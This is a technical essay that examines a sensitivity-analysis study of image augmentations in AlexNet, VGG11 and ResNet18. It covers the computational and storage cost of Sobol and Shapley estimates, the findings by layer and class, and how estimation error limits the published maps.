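The test functions are a better guide to which formula to use for hidden units than to how many samples to take. Jansen's formula is better for inert inputs whatever the function, provided the photograph stays fixed, but the number of rows needed for an influential input depends on how often the unit fires and how similar its indices are.

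A program could test this during the actual analysis by adding artificial units with known indices, such as the two class-and-hue units above, to the table of activations. It can calculate their outputs from the sampled class and hue shift, without extra forward passes, and estimate their indices with the same code as for the real units. If the estimates for an artificial unit that fires for 1% of images are far from the true values, there is little reason to trust the estimates for equally selective real units.

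## What the Monte Carlo samples cost

More forward passes make every estimate more accurate, but they take time and produce more data. Kharyuk and colleagues list how many images they ran through each network, so readers can work out how much computation the indices and Shapley values required and what else it could have been used for.

### Counting the passes

| Network | Set | Sobol indices | Shapley values |
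|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | $2^{17} \times 18$ = 2,359,296 | 256 × 15 × 64 × 16 = 3,932,160 |
| AlexNet | 2 | $2^{17} \times 22$ = 2,883,584 | 256 × 20 × 64 × 16 = 5,242,880 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | $2^{17} \times 18$ = 2,359,296 | 256 × 15 × 64 × 8 = 1,966,080 |
| ResNet18 | 2 | $2^{17} \times 22$ = 2,883,584 | 256 × 20 × 64 × 8 = 2,621,440 |
| VGG11 | 1 | $2^{15} \times 18$ = 589,824 | 128 × 15 × 32 × 8 = 491,520 |
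| VGG11 | 2 | $2^{15} \times 22$ = 720,896 | 128 × 20 × 32 × 8 = 655,360 |

In the Sobol column, the power of two is the base sample size $N$, and 18 or 22 is the number of matrices. In the Shapley column, the factors are the numbers of random orders, variables (15 or 20, without grouping), outer samples and inner samples.

These passes can be used for every activation in a network, but each network needs its own. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) follows the same rule for a simulator of human physiology. It uses one Sobol sample for all six outputs of a run, but a separate sample for each combination of scenario and sex, because each combination is a different model.

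These samples are large for this field. The atlas planned 64 rows per model. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026), on the design of two satellites, used 1,000 rows and 18 inputs, which took 20,000 runs. AlexNet's Sobol run for set 1 is 118 times as long.

Kharyuk and colleagues also ran images through the networks to measure means and variances, and to compare augmentations applied one at a time. The comparison used 94 versions of each image: the original, one for each of the three augmentations without parameters, and ten for each of the nine with parameters. It used 50 images per class for AlexNet and ResNet18, and ten per class for VGG11.

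| Purpose | AlexNet | ResNet18 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol indices, both sets | 5,242,880 | 5,242,880 | 1,310,720 |
| Shapley values, both sets | 9,175,040 | 4,587,520 | 1,146,880 |
| Means and variances | 3,145,728 | 3,145,728 | 1,179,648 |
| One augmentation at a time | 4,700,000 | 4,700,000 | 940,000 |
| Total | 22,263,648 | 17,676,128 | 4,577,248 |

The totals are based on the assumption that every entry was a separate run, and they exclude the later experiments on damaged activations and isolated parts of the networks. For comparison, training a network on ImageNet for 90 epochs, as is common, takes about 115 million forward passes, each followed by a backward pass that takes more compute.

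About 2.6 million of AlexNet's passes were avoidable. They measured means and variances under the all-applied scheme, but the Sobol runs already contain this information because each row of $A$, $B$ and the mixed matrices, taken by itself, follows that scheme's distribution.

### What the Shapley budget could have bought

AlexNet's Shapley run uses 64 × 16 = 1,024 passes for each step of each order. Song and colleagues recommend one outer and three inner samples, which would use three passes per step. At that rate, the 3,932,160 passes for set 1 would have covered 87,381 random orders instead of 256. The number rises to about 93,600 if the variance for the last step of each order comes from a separate sample, as in the cost formula in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*.

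For the toy unit $f = 2a + b + 2ab$, 256 orders with the study's allocation give a standard error of 0.015 in the share of $a$. Using the same number of passes on 87,381 orders reduces it to 0.003.

A more general guarantee comes from *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. To keep the error of a share below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to use

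$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)\, r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

orders, where $r$ is the range of the variable's credits. In the worst case the credits range over the whole variance, so $r = 1$. At 95% confidence, 256 orders then guarantee an error below 8.5 percentage points, and 87,381 orders guarantee one below 0.5. This covers only the choice of orders, not the noise within each step.

Treating each augmentation as a single player would reduce Set 1 to eight players and increase the number of orders the same passes cover to 163,840. Goda's algorithm needs only nine passes per order with eight players, so it would cover about 437,000.

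### Why storage can run out first

One pass through AlexNet produces 205,672 recorded activations. At four bytes each, they take up 0.82 megabytes, about five times as much as the uncompressed input image. The 2,359,296 passes of the Sobol run for set 1 produce 1.94 terabytes.

| Network | Activations per pass | Megabytes per pass | Sobol run, set 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 205,672 | 0.82 | 1.9 TB |
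| ResNet18 | 553,448 | 2.2 | 5.2 TB |
| VGG11 | 1,539,560 | 6.2 | 3.6 TB |

A graphics processor that handles 1,000 images per second would finish AlexNet's run in 39 minutes, but a hard disk writing 200 megabytes per second would need 2.7 hours to save the results. Storing the activations from all of AlexNet's runs would take 18 terabytes.

Kharyuk and colleagues don't explain why they gave VGG11 a quarter as many rows as the other two networks. With the same $N$, VGG11 would have needed 14.5 terabytes for set 1, so storage may have been one reason. Computation may have been another, since VGG11 needs about ten times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet.

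They write that they saved the activations and calculated the sensitivity values afterwards. Their 49.4-gigabyte public data deposit contains the finished values and the sampled parameters but lists no raw activations. This is sensible, since anyone with the parameters, the images and the network can regenerate the activations.

Processing one checkpoint at a time and deleting its activations before starting the next saves space. The activations at AlexNet's largest checkpoint take up 612 gigabytes over the run. But the images have to go through the network again for every checkpoint, although each pass can stop at that checkpoint.

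### Updating the indices as images arrive

The running totals described earlier remove the storage problem, because the program can discard the activations after each group of passes. The means, variances and covariances behind the estimators all have update rules. Iooss (2020), in *Iterative estimation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis*, gives these two:

$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}(y_n - \mu_{n-1}),$$

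$$C_n = C_{n-1} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,(a_n - \mu^A_{n-1})(b_n - \mu^B_{n-1}).$$

The first updates a mean when the $n$-th value $y_n$ arrives. The second updates a sum that, divided by $n-1$, gives the covariance of two outputs, $a_n$ and $b_n$. The first-order index is then the correlation between the activations from $B$ and those from $A^{(i)}$.

For example, suppose the toy unit gives the pairs $(-1, 5)$, $(5, -1)$ and $(5, 5)$, all with $a = 1$. After the first pair, $C$ is 0 and the means are $-1$ and $5$. The second pair adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 \times (-6) = -18$ and brings both means to 2. The third adds $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 \times 3 = 6$, so $C = -12$. Storing all three pairs, subtracting their final means of 3, and summing the products of the differences also gives $-12$.

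With the product and squared-difference formulas, first-order and total indices for set 1 need 26 running totals per activation. At eight bytes each, the totals for all of AlexNet take 43 megabytes, about 45,000 times less than the stored activations. Adding second-order indices raises this to roughly 100 megabytes. The program also has to hold the 18 sets of activations from the current row, which take another 15 megabytes.

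Terraz, Ribés and colleagues (2017) computed Sobol indices on a much larger scale with a system called Melissa. Their fluid simulation used a mesh of 10 million cells over 100 time steps, which gave about a billion outputs. They ran 8,000 simulations in 1 hour and 27 minutes on up to 28,672 processor cores and avoided writing 48 terabytes of files.

Ribés (2021) gives more detail in *MELISSA*. Two injectors released dye into the fluid, and each injector had three uncertain inputs: the dye's concentration and the injection's width and duration. Six inputs need eight simulations per row, so the 8,000 simulations correspond to $N = 1{,}000$. The simulations sent their results to a separate server, which kept all its statistics in 491 gigabytes of memory.

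Each group of eight simulations ran 13% faster on average than when it wrote its results to disk. But the server needed enough nodes to process results without slowing the simulations, which used 56,500 processor hours with 15 server nodes and 34,000 with 32. Later studies with Melissa grew to 80,000 simulations and avoided storing up to 288 terabytes, according to a second paper called *Melissa* (Schouler, Caulk and colleagues, 2023).

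Melissa used about half a kilobyte of memory per output. At that rate, VGG11's 1.5 million activations would need less than a gigabyte. A network analysis has far fewer outputs than the fluid simulation and far more runs. Running totals suit it well because their size doesn't depend on the number of runs. Ribés and Raffin (2020), in *The Challenges of In Situ Analysis for Multiple Simulations*, add that results can arrive in any order, so a failed job can run again.

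Running totals require choosing the statistics in advance, and some statistics can't be computed from totals. Quantiles, for example, normally require ranking every value. *Large scale in transit computation of quantiles for ensemble runs* (Ribés, Terraz and colleagues, 2019) approximates them by moving each estimate slightly up or down after every simulation. Kharyuk and colleagues' comparison of single augmentations has the same problem because it uses rank correlations.

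A program that keeps only totals also can't use SALib's bootstrap, which resamples stored rows. Melissa instead computes confidence intervals with a formula for large samples. A program could also keep separate totals for, say, 32 blocks of 4,096 rows and measure how much the indices vary between blocks. For AlexNet, this would take about 1.4 gigabytes.

### How the cost grows

| Passes needed | 10 variables | 20 variables | 30 variables |
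|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, first-order and total, per row | 12 | 22 | 32 |
| Sobol, with second-order, per row | 22 | 42 | 62 |
| Shapley, random orders, per order | 27 | 57 | 87 |
| Shapley, Goda's algorithm, per order | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| Shapley, every set once | 3,066 | 3,145,722 | 3.2 billion |

The third and fifth rows assume one outer and three inner samples, and leave out the separate sample for the total variance. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) gives the number of model evaluations needed to go through every set as $N_V + (2^d - 2)N_I N_O$, where $N_V$ is the size of that separate sample. This method is practical for ten augmentations but not for thirty. For the other methods, the number of evaluations grows linearly or nearly linearly with the number of variables.

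Adding augmentations increases the computation needed by more than the table suggests, because each augmentation's share of the variance tends to shrink. Suppose doubling the number of variables halves a typical variable's first-order and total indices. By the square-root formula for small first-order indices, the standard error falls by only 29%. Keeping the standard error in the same proportion to the index therefore takes twice as many rows. Each row also takes nearly twice as many passes, so the total number of passes roughly quadruples.

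Precision is expensive too. With independent random samples, half the error takes four times as many passes. For AlexNet and set 1, a small first-order index whose total index is 0.5 has these standard errors:

| $N$ | Standard error | Forward passes | Storage if all activations are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 147,456 | 0.12 TB |
| 32,768 | 0.0055 | 589,824 | 0.49 TB |
| 131,072 | 0.0028 | 2,359,296 | 1.9 TB |
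| 524,288 | 0.0014 | 9,437,184 | 7.8 TB |

Kharyuk and colleagues used the first sample size for isolated parts of the networks, the second for VGG11 and the third for AlexNet and ResNet18. For the same total index, VGG11's errors are therefore about twice as large as those of the other two networks.

### Cheaper designs

Grouping saves the most passes in the Shapley calculation. Local blur has a switch and five parameters, which take 1,572,864 AlexNet passes as six separate players but would take 262,144 as one. Grouping every augmentation this way would halve the passes for set 2, from 5,242,880 to 2,621,440, with the same number of orders.

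Dropping second-order indices would save about 2.4 million of AlexNet's Sobol passes over both sets, but it would rule out the more precise first-order estimators described earlier.

In other fields, a preliminary test with few model runs often removes unimportant inputs before the much larger main analysis. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* planned to use such a test to keep only three to six inputs per model, but its formula still required 6,144 runs, about four times the limit of 1,500. This kind of test is less useful for a whole network because an augmentation that has no effect on one unit may strongly affect another.

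Recording fewer checkpoints reduces storage but not the number of forward passes. VGG11's first checkpoint holds 802,816 activations, more than half of the network's total, so leaving it out would cut storage from 3.6 terabytes to 1.7. Leaving out the deepest checkpoints instead lets each pass stop early.

Averaging each unit's activations over its grid before storing them saves far more. Each AlexNet pass would store 10,344 numbers instead of 205,672, and the Sobol run for set 1 would shrink from 1.9 terabytes to 98 gigabytes. Kharyuk and colleagues also averaged over positions for their correlation analysis, but only after computing the sensitivity values, so they still had to process all the activations.

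Averaging the indices over positions and averaging the activations first can give opposite results. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and a horizontal flip swaps them. The flip explains all the variance at each position, so the average index is 1. But the average activation is always 0.5, so it has no variance to explain. Averaging activations within small blocks is a compromise. Three-by-three blocks would reduce AlexNet's first checkpoint from 46,656 activations to 5,184 and still leave a nine-by-nine map for each unit.

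## Sensitivity measured in AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18

Kharyuk and colleagues took three image classifiers, already trained on ImageNet, from the neural network library PyTorch. AlexNet dates from 2012. VGG11, from 2014, has more layers and smaller filters. ResNet18, published in 2016, has *skip connections*, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output.

No one seems to have made comparable measurements for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, so the evidence is limited to convolutional networks that are about ten years old. The January 2026 revision of the study has the same accuracy figures and class rankings as the first version. Kharyuk and colleagues list a companion dataset based on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, but all the results below come from ImageNet.

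| Network | Units at successive convolutional checkpoints | Width of each unit's grid | Fully connected checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64, 192, 384, 256, 256 | 27, 13, 13, 13, 6 | 3 |
| VGG11 | 64, 128, 256, 512, 512 | 112, 56, 28, 14, 7 | 3 |
| ResNet18 | 64, 64, 128, 256, 512 | 56, 56, 28, 14, 1 | 1 |

The last checkpoint in each network has 1,000 units, one for each ImageNet class. The network predicts the class whose unit has the highest activation.

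### Accuracy under one augmentation

Before looking at activations, Kharyuk and colleagues measured how much each augmentation, applied alone, reduces accuracy on the validation images. They drew three sets of parameters per image where there were parameters to draw. These are the percentages of images that each network classified correctly:

| Augmentation | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
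| None | 56.3 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| Hue | 33.9 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| Grayscale | 34.0 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| Erasing | 39.7 | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 45.1 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Contrast | 46.3 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| Saturation | 47.0 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| Rotation | 49.1 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| Brightness | 49.6 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Rolling | 50.4 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| Local blur | 55.0 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Sharpening | 55.9 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
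| Horizontal flip | 56.2 | 68.8 | 69.6 |

Changing or removing the colours reduces accuracy the most in all three networks. AlexNet loses 40% of its correct answers when the images turn grey, while the other two lose about 20%. Erasing has the third-largest effect on AlexNet and ResNet18, but Gaussian blur affects VGG11 slightly more than erasing does.

Kharyuk and colleagues write that ResNet18 loses the smallest proportion of its accuracy under every augmentation except erasing, where VGG11 loses less. VGG11 also loses less under sharpening and local blur, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point.

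A small loss of accuracy doesn't imply a small effect on the activations. Flipping the image barely lowers accuracy, yet the Shapley maps for flips show clear spatial structure. This makes sense because a flip moves a dog's head from the left of the grid to the right, which changes the activations in both places, but the network can still recognise the dog. Sharpening affects accuracy just as little, and it does have low first-order indices and Shapley values at the convolutional checkpoints.

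### From augmentations to classes

The class of the image explains more of the variance in layers closer to the output, and the augmentations explain less. The first-order index of class rises with depth in all three networks. Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that units become more specialised in recognising the target towards the output. They describe this trend from the maps and don't give average values for each layer in the text.

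The two trends partly reflect the same change. As the variance due to class grows, blur's share of the total variance shrinks even if the network has not suppressed the effect of blur.

Some units deep in the networks remain sensitive to simple changes. Kharyuk and colleagues show three examples:

- Unit 301 at AlexNet's third checkpoint is sensitive to grayscale and saturation.
- Unit 462 at VGG11's last convolutional checkpoint is sensitive to erasing.
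- Unit 193 at ResNet18's fourth checkpoint is sensitive to rolling and local blur.

They add that sensitivity sometimes increases with depth, which surprised them, but they don't report how many units behave this way. The AlexNet example is also not very deep, since two more convolutional checkpoints and three fully connected ones follow it. The VGG11 example is stronger evidence because that unit comes after all the convolutional layers.

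### Order and partition

The order of the augmentations has low first-order indices and low Shapley values but high total indices. Kharyuk and colleagues infer that order acts through interactions with the other variables. This is plausible because the effect of swapping two augmentations depends on their settings. However, the high total indices could also be an artefact of how the program samples photographs.

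The low Shapley values are consistent with the high total indices. When both are computed with the same independent inputs, a variable's Shapley value is at least its total index divided by the number of variables, so a variable in set 1 with a total index of 0.4 could have a Shapley value as low as 0.05. The switched scheme also leaves out some augmentations, so order has fewer ways to change the image.

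The partition (training or validation set) has noticeable Shapley values, but its first-order and second-order indices show no sensitivity, which is harder to explain. Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that the partition matters "in a higher-level sense". But if the program used one fixed photograph for each class and partition, changing the partition would change the photograph, and the second-order index for class and partition should reflect that. The lack of sensitivity in that index suggests either that the program chooses photographs in some other way or that the Shapley values for the partition are partly error.

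### What the maps look like

The same augmentation can produce different maps depending on the measure. For rolling, the first-order maps show bars along the borders, while the Shapley maps are more uniform. The bars probably mark the visible seam left when rolling pushes pixels off one edge and brings them back at the opposite edge. This seam lies up to a fifth of the way into the image, and its position depends only on the shift, so it affects the average activation there. In the middle of the image, a shift replaces one piece of a photograph with another. This changes individual activations but has little effect on their average over many photographs, so it appears as interaction.

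Erasing and local blur produce local patterns in both the first-order and Shapley maps, and the pattern for local blur is an elliptical blob. Some units show hardly any first-order sensitivity to local blur, but the blob still appears in their total maps for local blur and for the other variables in the set. A blob in the total map for hue is therefore not evidence that the unit detects colour in the middle of the picture.

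The blob's location also comes from the experimental setup. The ranges for the ellipse's size and position keep local blur away from the image's edges, so a unit near the edge of an early grid cannot respond to it.

Kharyuk and colleagues correlated the units' sensitivity with their coefficient of variation at each position and found areas of positive and negative correlation. They liken these areas to the "on" and "off" regions of neurons in the visual system, where some neurons have a centre with an opposite surround. But photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and erasing and local blur both act mainly there, so these factors could produce a difference between centre and surround without any such organisation in the network. Running the same images through an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from the images alone.

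### Which sensitivities go together

Kharyuk and colleagues averaged each unit's values over its grid and calculated rank correlations between variables across the units of a checkpoint. Units sensitive to grayscale also tend to be sensitive to saturation and hue, according to both first-order indices and Shapley values. Grayscale correlates more with saturation at early checkpoints and more with hue at deeper ones. These correlations decline to zero near the end of the convolutional layers, except at AlexNet's last convolutional checkpoint.

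Horizontal flip, rolling and rotation, which all move the contents of the image, are also positively correlated, as are brightness and grayscale. In the total indices, erasing stands apart from the other augmentations at several early checkpoints.

The correlations between grayscale and saturation or hue are some of the best evidence in the study that the sensitivity values reflect real properties of the units. Grayscale is in set 1, while saturation and hue are in set 2, so the estimates come from separate runs with different augmentations, and sampling error in one run could not easily produce the correlations. Class could still account for part of them, because a unit dominated by class has low shares for every augmentation in both sets. But that would affect all pairs of augmentations about equally, not just the colour ones.

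In a second analysis, Kharyuk and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a map which variable it belongs to. Each map is a list of numbers, one for each position. They used *linear discriminant analysis*, which takes maps whose variables are known and finds the weighted sums of those numbers that best separate the variables. They trained it on four fifths of a checkpoint's units, tested it on the rest, and repeated the five-way split 100 times.

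At the first checkpoint, the method separates the variables well in every network. Accuracy falls with depth, although erasing stays recognisable at the deepest convolutional checkpoints. Class becomes easier to recognise again near the output. The method tends to mistake the colour augmentations in set 2 for one another.

Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that the network cancels out the augmentations as the signal moves deeper. The shrinking grids offer a simpler explanation for part of the decline. A VGG11 map has 12,544 positions at the first checkpoint and 49 at the last convolutional one, and a ResNet18 map ends up as a single number, so the method has far fewer values to analyze. In AlexNet, three successive checkpoints have grids of the same size, and the last of the three is an exception to the downward trend.

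### Segments cut out of the network

A deep unit may be sensitive to hue because of the layers just before it or because earlier layers pass the effect along. To investigate this, Kharyuk and colleagues split AlexNet and ResNet18 into segments between consecutive checkpoints and fed images directly into each segment.

An image has three channels, but a segment in the middle of AlexNet may take 192. They therefore converted each image to hue, saturation and value (roughly, lightness), and repeated one of these three to fill the segment's input channels. They examined only hand-picked units that had been among the most sensitive in the whole network.

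For each segment, Kharyuk and colleagues calculated the correlations between sensitivities to different variables and compared the resulting table with the tables from the intact network. Isolated segments matched several places in the network about equally well. If the sensitivities came mainly from the segment itself, each isolated segment should have matched its own place best. Kharyuk and colleagues take this result as a sign that relative sensitivities carry through the whole convolutional part of the network.

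The tables may instead look alike because the augmentations are related to each other in the same way for every segment. Grayscale and low saturation both remove colour, whichever segment receives the image. Most segments also received input quite unlike what they normally process, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of the intact network.

The segments' results were closest to the original network's for the value input and furthest for the saturation input. In ResNet18, even tables from distant segments resembled each other, which Kharyuk and colleagues attribute to skip connections. This is a reasonable guess, but AlexNet and ResNet18 also differ in many other ways.

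### The most sensitive classes

At the last checkpoint, each unit's sensitivity is the sensitivity of one class score. If the unit for "television" has a high index for erasing, the score for television depends on the erased rectangle. Kharyuk and colleagues list the five classes most sensitive to each augmentation, once by first-order index and once by Shapley value.

AlexNet's list for erasing is the most convincing. Its top five classes by first-order index are screen (0.06), television (0.05), monitor (0.04), lighter and pedestal (both 0.03). An erased rectangle looks rather like a blank screen, so enlarging or moving it could well change the score for "television". ResNet18's list also includes screen, television and monitor. AlexNet's top five by Shapley value are rock python (0.58), magnetic compass, paperknife, maraca and ladle, which have no obvious connection with rectangles.

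There are 12 augmentations and three networks, so each measure produces 36 lists. Counting the classes that appear in both of two lists for the same augmentation gives a simple check on all of them:

| Lists compared | Shared classes in 36 comparisons | Expected if the lists were random |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index, two different networks | 15 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value, two different networks | 0 | 0.9 |
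| First-order index and Shapley value, same network | 2 | 0.9 |

The first-order lists agree across networks far more often than expected by chance. For example, tree frog is among the five classes most sensitive to grayscale in all three networks. Some of this agreement could come from shared sampling error if the networks processed the same sampled images. The Shapley lists agree across networks no more than random lists would, and the two measures barely agree even within one network.

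Some individual entries also look doubtful. In VGG11, "cliff dwelling" tops the first-order lists for contrast, saturation, hue, horizontal flip and local blur, with indices from 0.12 to 0.21. These five indices add up to 0.89, which leaves little of the variance to the class of the image, and the high values seem more likely to come from sampling error than from a real response. Kharyuk and colleagues explain the flip result by noting that a cliff dwelling looks much the same when flipped, but that should make the index low, because the score would hardly change.

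### Other measurements of sensitivity by depth

Before Kharyuk and colleagues compared influences on a network's activations, *understanding deep features with CG* had used computer-generated images to measure the relative importance of different scene factors in AlexNet, a VGG network and a network trained to recognise places. It also found important differences between layers and between networks.

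Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, developed a measure that is closely related to Sobol indices. They apply every transformation in a set, such as 25 rotations, to every image in a sample. For one activation $f$, with image $x$ and transformation $t$, their *normalised variance* is

$$NV = \frac{E_x\big[V_t(f)\big]}{E_t\big[V_x(f)\big]}.$$

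The numerator is the variance across transformations of the same image, averaged over images. The denominator is the variance across images under the same transformation, averaged over transformations. A value of 0 means the transformations have no effect, and a value above 1 means they matter more than the choice of image.

If the image and the transformation are independent inputs, the normalised variance has numerator $V_t + V_{xt}$ and denominator $V_x + V_{xt}$. It is therefore the total index of the transformation divided by the total index of the image. In the toy unit $f = 2a + b + 2ab$, let $a$ be the transformation and $b$ the image. The normalised variance is then $8/5 = 1.6$.

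Quiroga and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on rotated, scaled or shifted images from MNIST and CIFAR10. Training with more varied transformations made the networks more invariant, mostly in the fully connected layers and sometimes in the last convolutional ones. This fits the finding that augmentations explain less of the variance in layers closer to the output.

They also trained 30 copies of each network from different random starting weights and found nearly the same average invariance in each layer. This is reassuring for Kharyuk and colleagues' trends by depth, which come from one trained copy of each network. The reassurance doesn't extend to individual units, because unit 462 in a retrained VGG11 would probably do something else. The measure gave the same results on training and test images, so it is less likely that the partition has a large effect.

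Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, studied smooth deformations, which shift neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it slightly. For a whole layer $f$, they define the sensitivity to a random deformation $\tau$ as

$$D = \frac{E\,\lVert f(\tau(x)) - f(x)\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert^2},$$

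which compares the effect of the deformation with the typical difference between two images. $G$ is the same ratio for random pixel noise that changes the image by the same amount, and $R = D/G$ is the relative sensitivity.

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, $R$ falls layer by layer. To find out why, Tomasini and colleagues randomly rewired the connections between the units of successive layers but kept each filter intact. $R$ still fell, but by less. They conclude that part of the drop comes from filters that average over neighbouring positions, and the rest from the way layers combine different units.

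Training also makes the networks more sensitive to noise. Tomasini and colleagues trace this to the ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero. Noise that is as often negative as positive would mostly cancel when the network averages over neighbouring positions, but it adds up once the negative half is removed. In their simplified model, $G$ grows with depth while $D$ shrinks, and both changes lower $R$.

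This steady decline is largely compatible with Kharyuk and colleagues' remark that sensitivity sometimes increases with depth, because $R$ describes a whole layer and a few sensitive units among hundreds would barely affect it. The kind of change also matters. Erasing a rectangle or removing the colour is not a smooth deformation, and the results for noise show that sensitivity to one kind of change can grow while sensitivity to another shrinks. The ResNet18 unit that responds to rolling comes closest to a real conflict, since rolling mostly shifts the image.

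The existing Sobol indices would allow a more direct comparison. Dividing an augmentation's total index by the total index of class gives roughly the normalised variance of Quiroga and colleagues, without new forward passes. The two measures don't match exactly because photographs of the same class also differ. Multiplying every index by its activation's variance, then averaging the numerator and denominator separately over each layer, would show whether the network as a whole becomes less sensitive to erasing or hue with depth, and which units are exceptions.

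## How estimation error limits sensitivity maps

Kharyuk and colleagues advise readers to treat any analysis of their maps "with caution due to the approximate nature of the results", but they don't say how approximate the results are. They give no confidence intervals for the indices or Shapley values, and no second estimate from fresh samples. They repeated the discriminant analysis 100 times, but each repeat only divides the same maps differently, so it can't reveal errors in the maps.

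The paper's separate runs for means and variances used the same matrix layout as the Sobol runs, with half as many rows, so the same formulas could have given a second estimate of every index. If the two sets of runs used different random points, the difference between the two estimates would show the error directly.

The error calculations below use the paper's sample sizes but do not appear in the paper. They assume that the rows are independent, that the program subtracts the mean, and that a few images don't dominate the activations.

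### Noise in the class scores

By the square-root formula, a first-order index near zero with a total index of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.0028 in AlexNet and ResNet18 and 0.0055 in VGG11. This error is small for a single class score, but the published lists show only the top five of each network's 1,000 scores. The largest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 3.24 standard errors above zero. Even if an augmentation had no first-order effect on any class, the top index in its list would therefore be about 0.009 in AlexNet and 0.018 in VGG11.

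| | AlexNet | ResNet18 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 noise values | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Published entries of 0.01 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Published entries of 0.02 | 24 | 30 | 3 |
| Published entries of 0.03 | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Published entries of 0.04 or more | 8 | 4 | 45 |

Noise of this size could produce the entries of 0.01 in AlexNet and ResNet18 and those of 0.02 in VGG11. Together, these are 27 of the 180 entries. The other 153 seem too large to be noise, since an entry printed as 0.02 was at least 0.015 before rounding, which is more than five standard errors in AlexNet. If the even spread of the Sobol sequence lowers the error, fewer entries are in doubt.

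A class's estimate can be clearly above zero while its rank remains uncertain. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 0.0039 in AlexNet and 0.0078 in VGG11. After allowing for rounding, the top class exceeds the second by more than two standard errors in only 9 of the 36 lists, and exceeds the fifth by that much in 23. In AlexNet's list for erasing, "screen" (0.06) is clearly ahead of "lighter" (0.03) but not of "television" (0.05).

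### The flip as a check on the formula

The horizontal flip gives a rough test of these error estimates. Its first-order index compares a class's average scores on flipped and unflipped images. Engineers usually train such networks on randomly flipped images, and flipping lowers the accuracy of all three by less than 0.1 percentage points. The two averages should therefore be almost equal, so the index should be close to zero for every class.

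The published values are higher than that. All five AlexNet entries for the flip are 0.02, ResNet18's list starts at 0.03 and VGG11's starts at 0.16. With half the images flipped, an index of 0.02 means the two averages differ by 0.28 standard deviations, and 0.16 means they differ by 0.8. If the true values are near zero, the real noise is about two times the formula's prediction for AlexNet, three times for ResNet18 and nine times for VGG11.

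AlexNet's and VGG11's lists for the flip also have three classes in common: missile, shield and snowmobile. Shared sampling error could explain the overlap, so the agreement between networks in the first-order lists is weaker evidence of real sensitivity than it appears.

VGG11's "cliff dwelling" class tops the lists for the flip and four other augmentations. Ordinary sampling error can't explain this, because an index of 0.20 is 36 standard errors above zero. The 2010 formula subtracts the same average product, $f(B)f(A)$, from every variable's estimate, so an error in that product can push one class up several lists at once, but not by this much. A few images with extreme scores or a mistake in the program seem more likely causes. Someone could check by rerunning the 720,896 images and saving only the class scores, which would take up 2.9 gigabytes.

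If each network's highest value for the flip is used as a noise threshold, far fewer entries exceed it: 28 of 60 in AlexNet, 4 in ResNet18 and 5 in VGG11, three of which are again "cliff dwelling". AlexNet's whole list for erasing passes, including screen, television and monitor. The scores for these three classes probably rise and fall together, as do their errors, so they count as fewer than three separate findings. In ResNet18 the same three classes have indices of 0.02, which is below the threshold. The threshold is less certain for erasing than for brightness or hue, because erasing is in set 1 and the flip is in set 2, which was run separately.

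The Shapley lists are harder to explain by sampling error. AlexNet's list for erasing starts with "rock python" at 0.58, and VGG11's starts with "Hungarian pointer" at 0.89. The earlier guarantee for random orders can cover all 1,000 classes at once. With 95% confidence, 256 orders keep every error below 14 percentage points, and 128 orders keep it below 20. Noise within each step adds a standard error of roughly 1 point for erasing in AlexNet and 3 in VGG11, if the activations are close to normal and their variance doesn't depend on the fixed variables. Errors of this size would leave most of both values intact.

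But 0.89 for erasing would mean that the score for "Hungarian pointer" hardly depends on what is in the photograph, which is implausible for a classifier. Heavily skewed scores would make the error larger than calculated here. Repeating the estimation with new random orders would show whether the same classes rank highest.

### If the program redraws the photograph

If the program picks a new photograph of the chosen class for every forward pass, it introduces an error that more samples would not remove. The paper does not specify whether the program does this, so what follows applies only if it does.

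Suppose the choice of photograph adds an independent amount to the activation and causes a fraction $r$ of its variance. Let $S_i$, $T_i$ and $Sh_i$ be the correct values without that contribution. With unlimited samples, the estimates would settle at

$$S_i' = (1-r)S_i, \qquad T_i' = (1-r)T_i + r, \qquad Sh_i' = (1-r)Sh_i + \frac{k_i}{d}\,r,$$

where $d$ is the number of players in the Shapley calculation and $k_i$ is the number that belong to augmentation $i$. As described earlier, the photographs add to every total index, while the Shapley players split their contribution equally, so an augmentation with many parameters collects more of it.

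With $r = 0.3$ and the 15 players of set 1, variables with no effect at all would get these values:

| | First-order index | Total index | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing (5 players) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rolling (3 players) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian blur (2 players) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Grayscale, sharpening or order (1 player each) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

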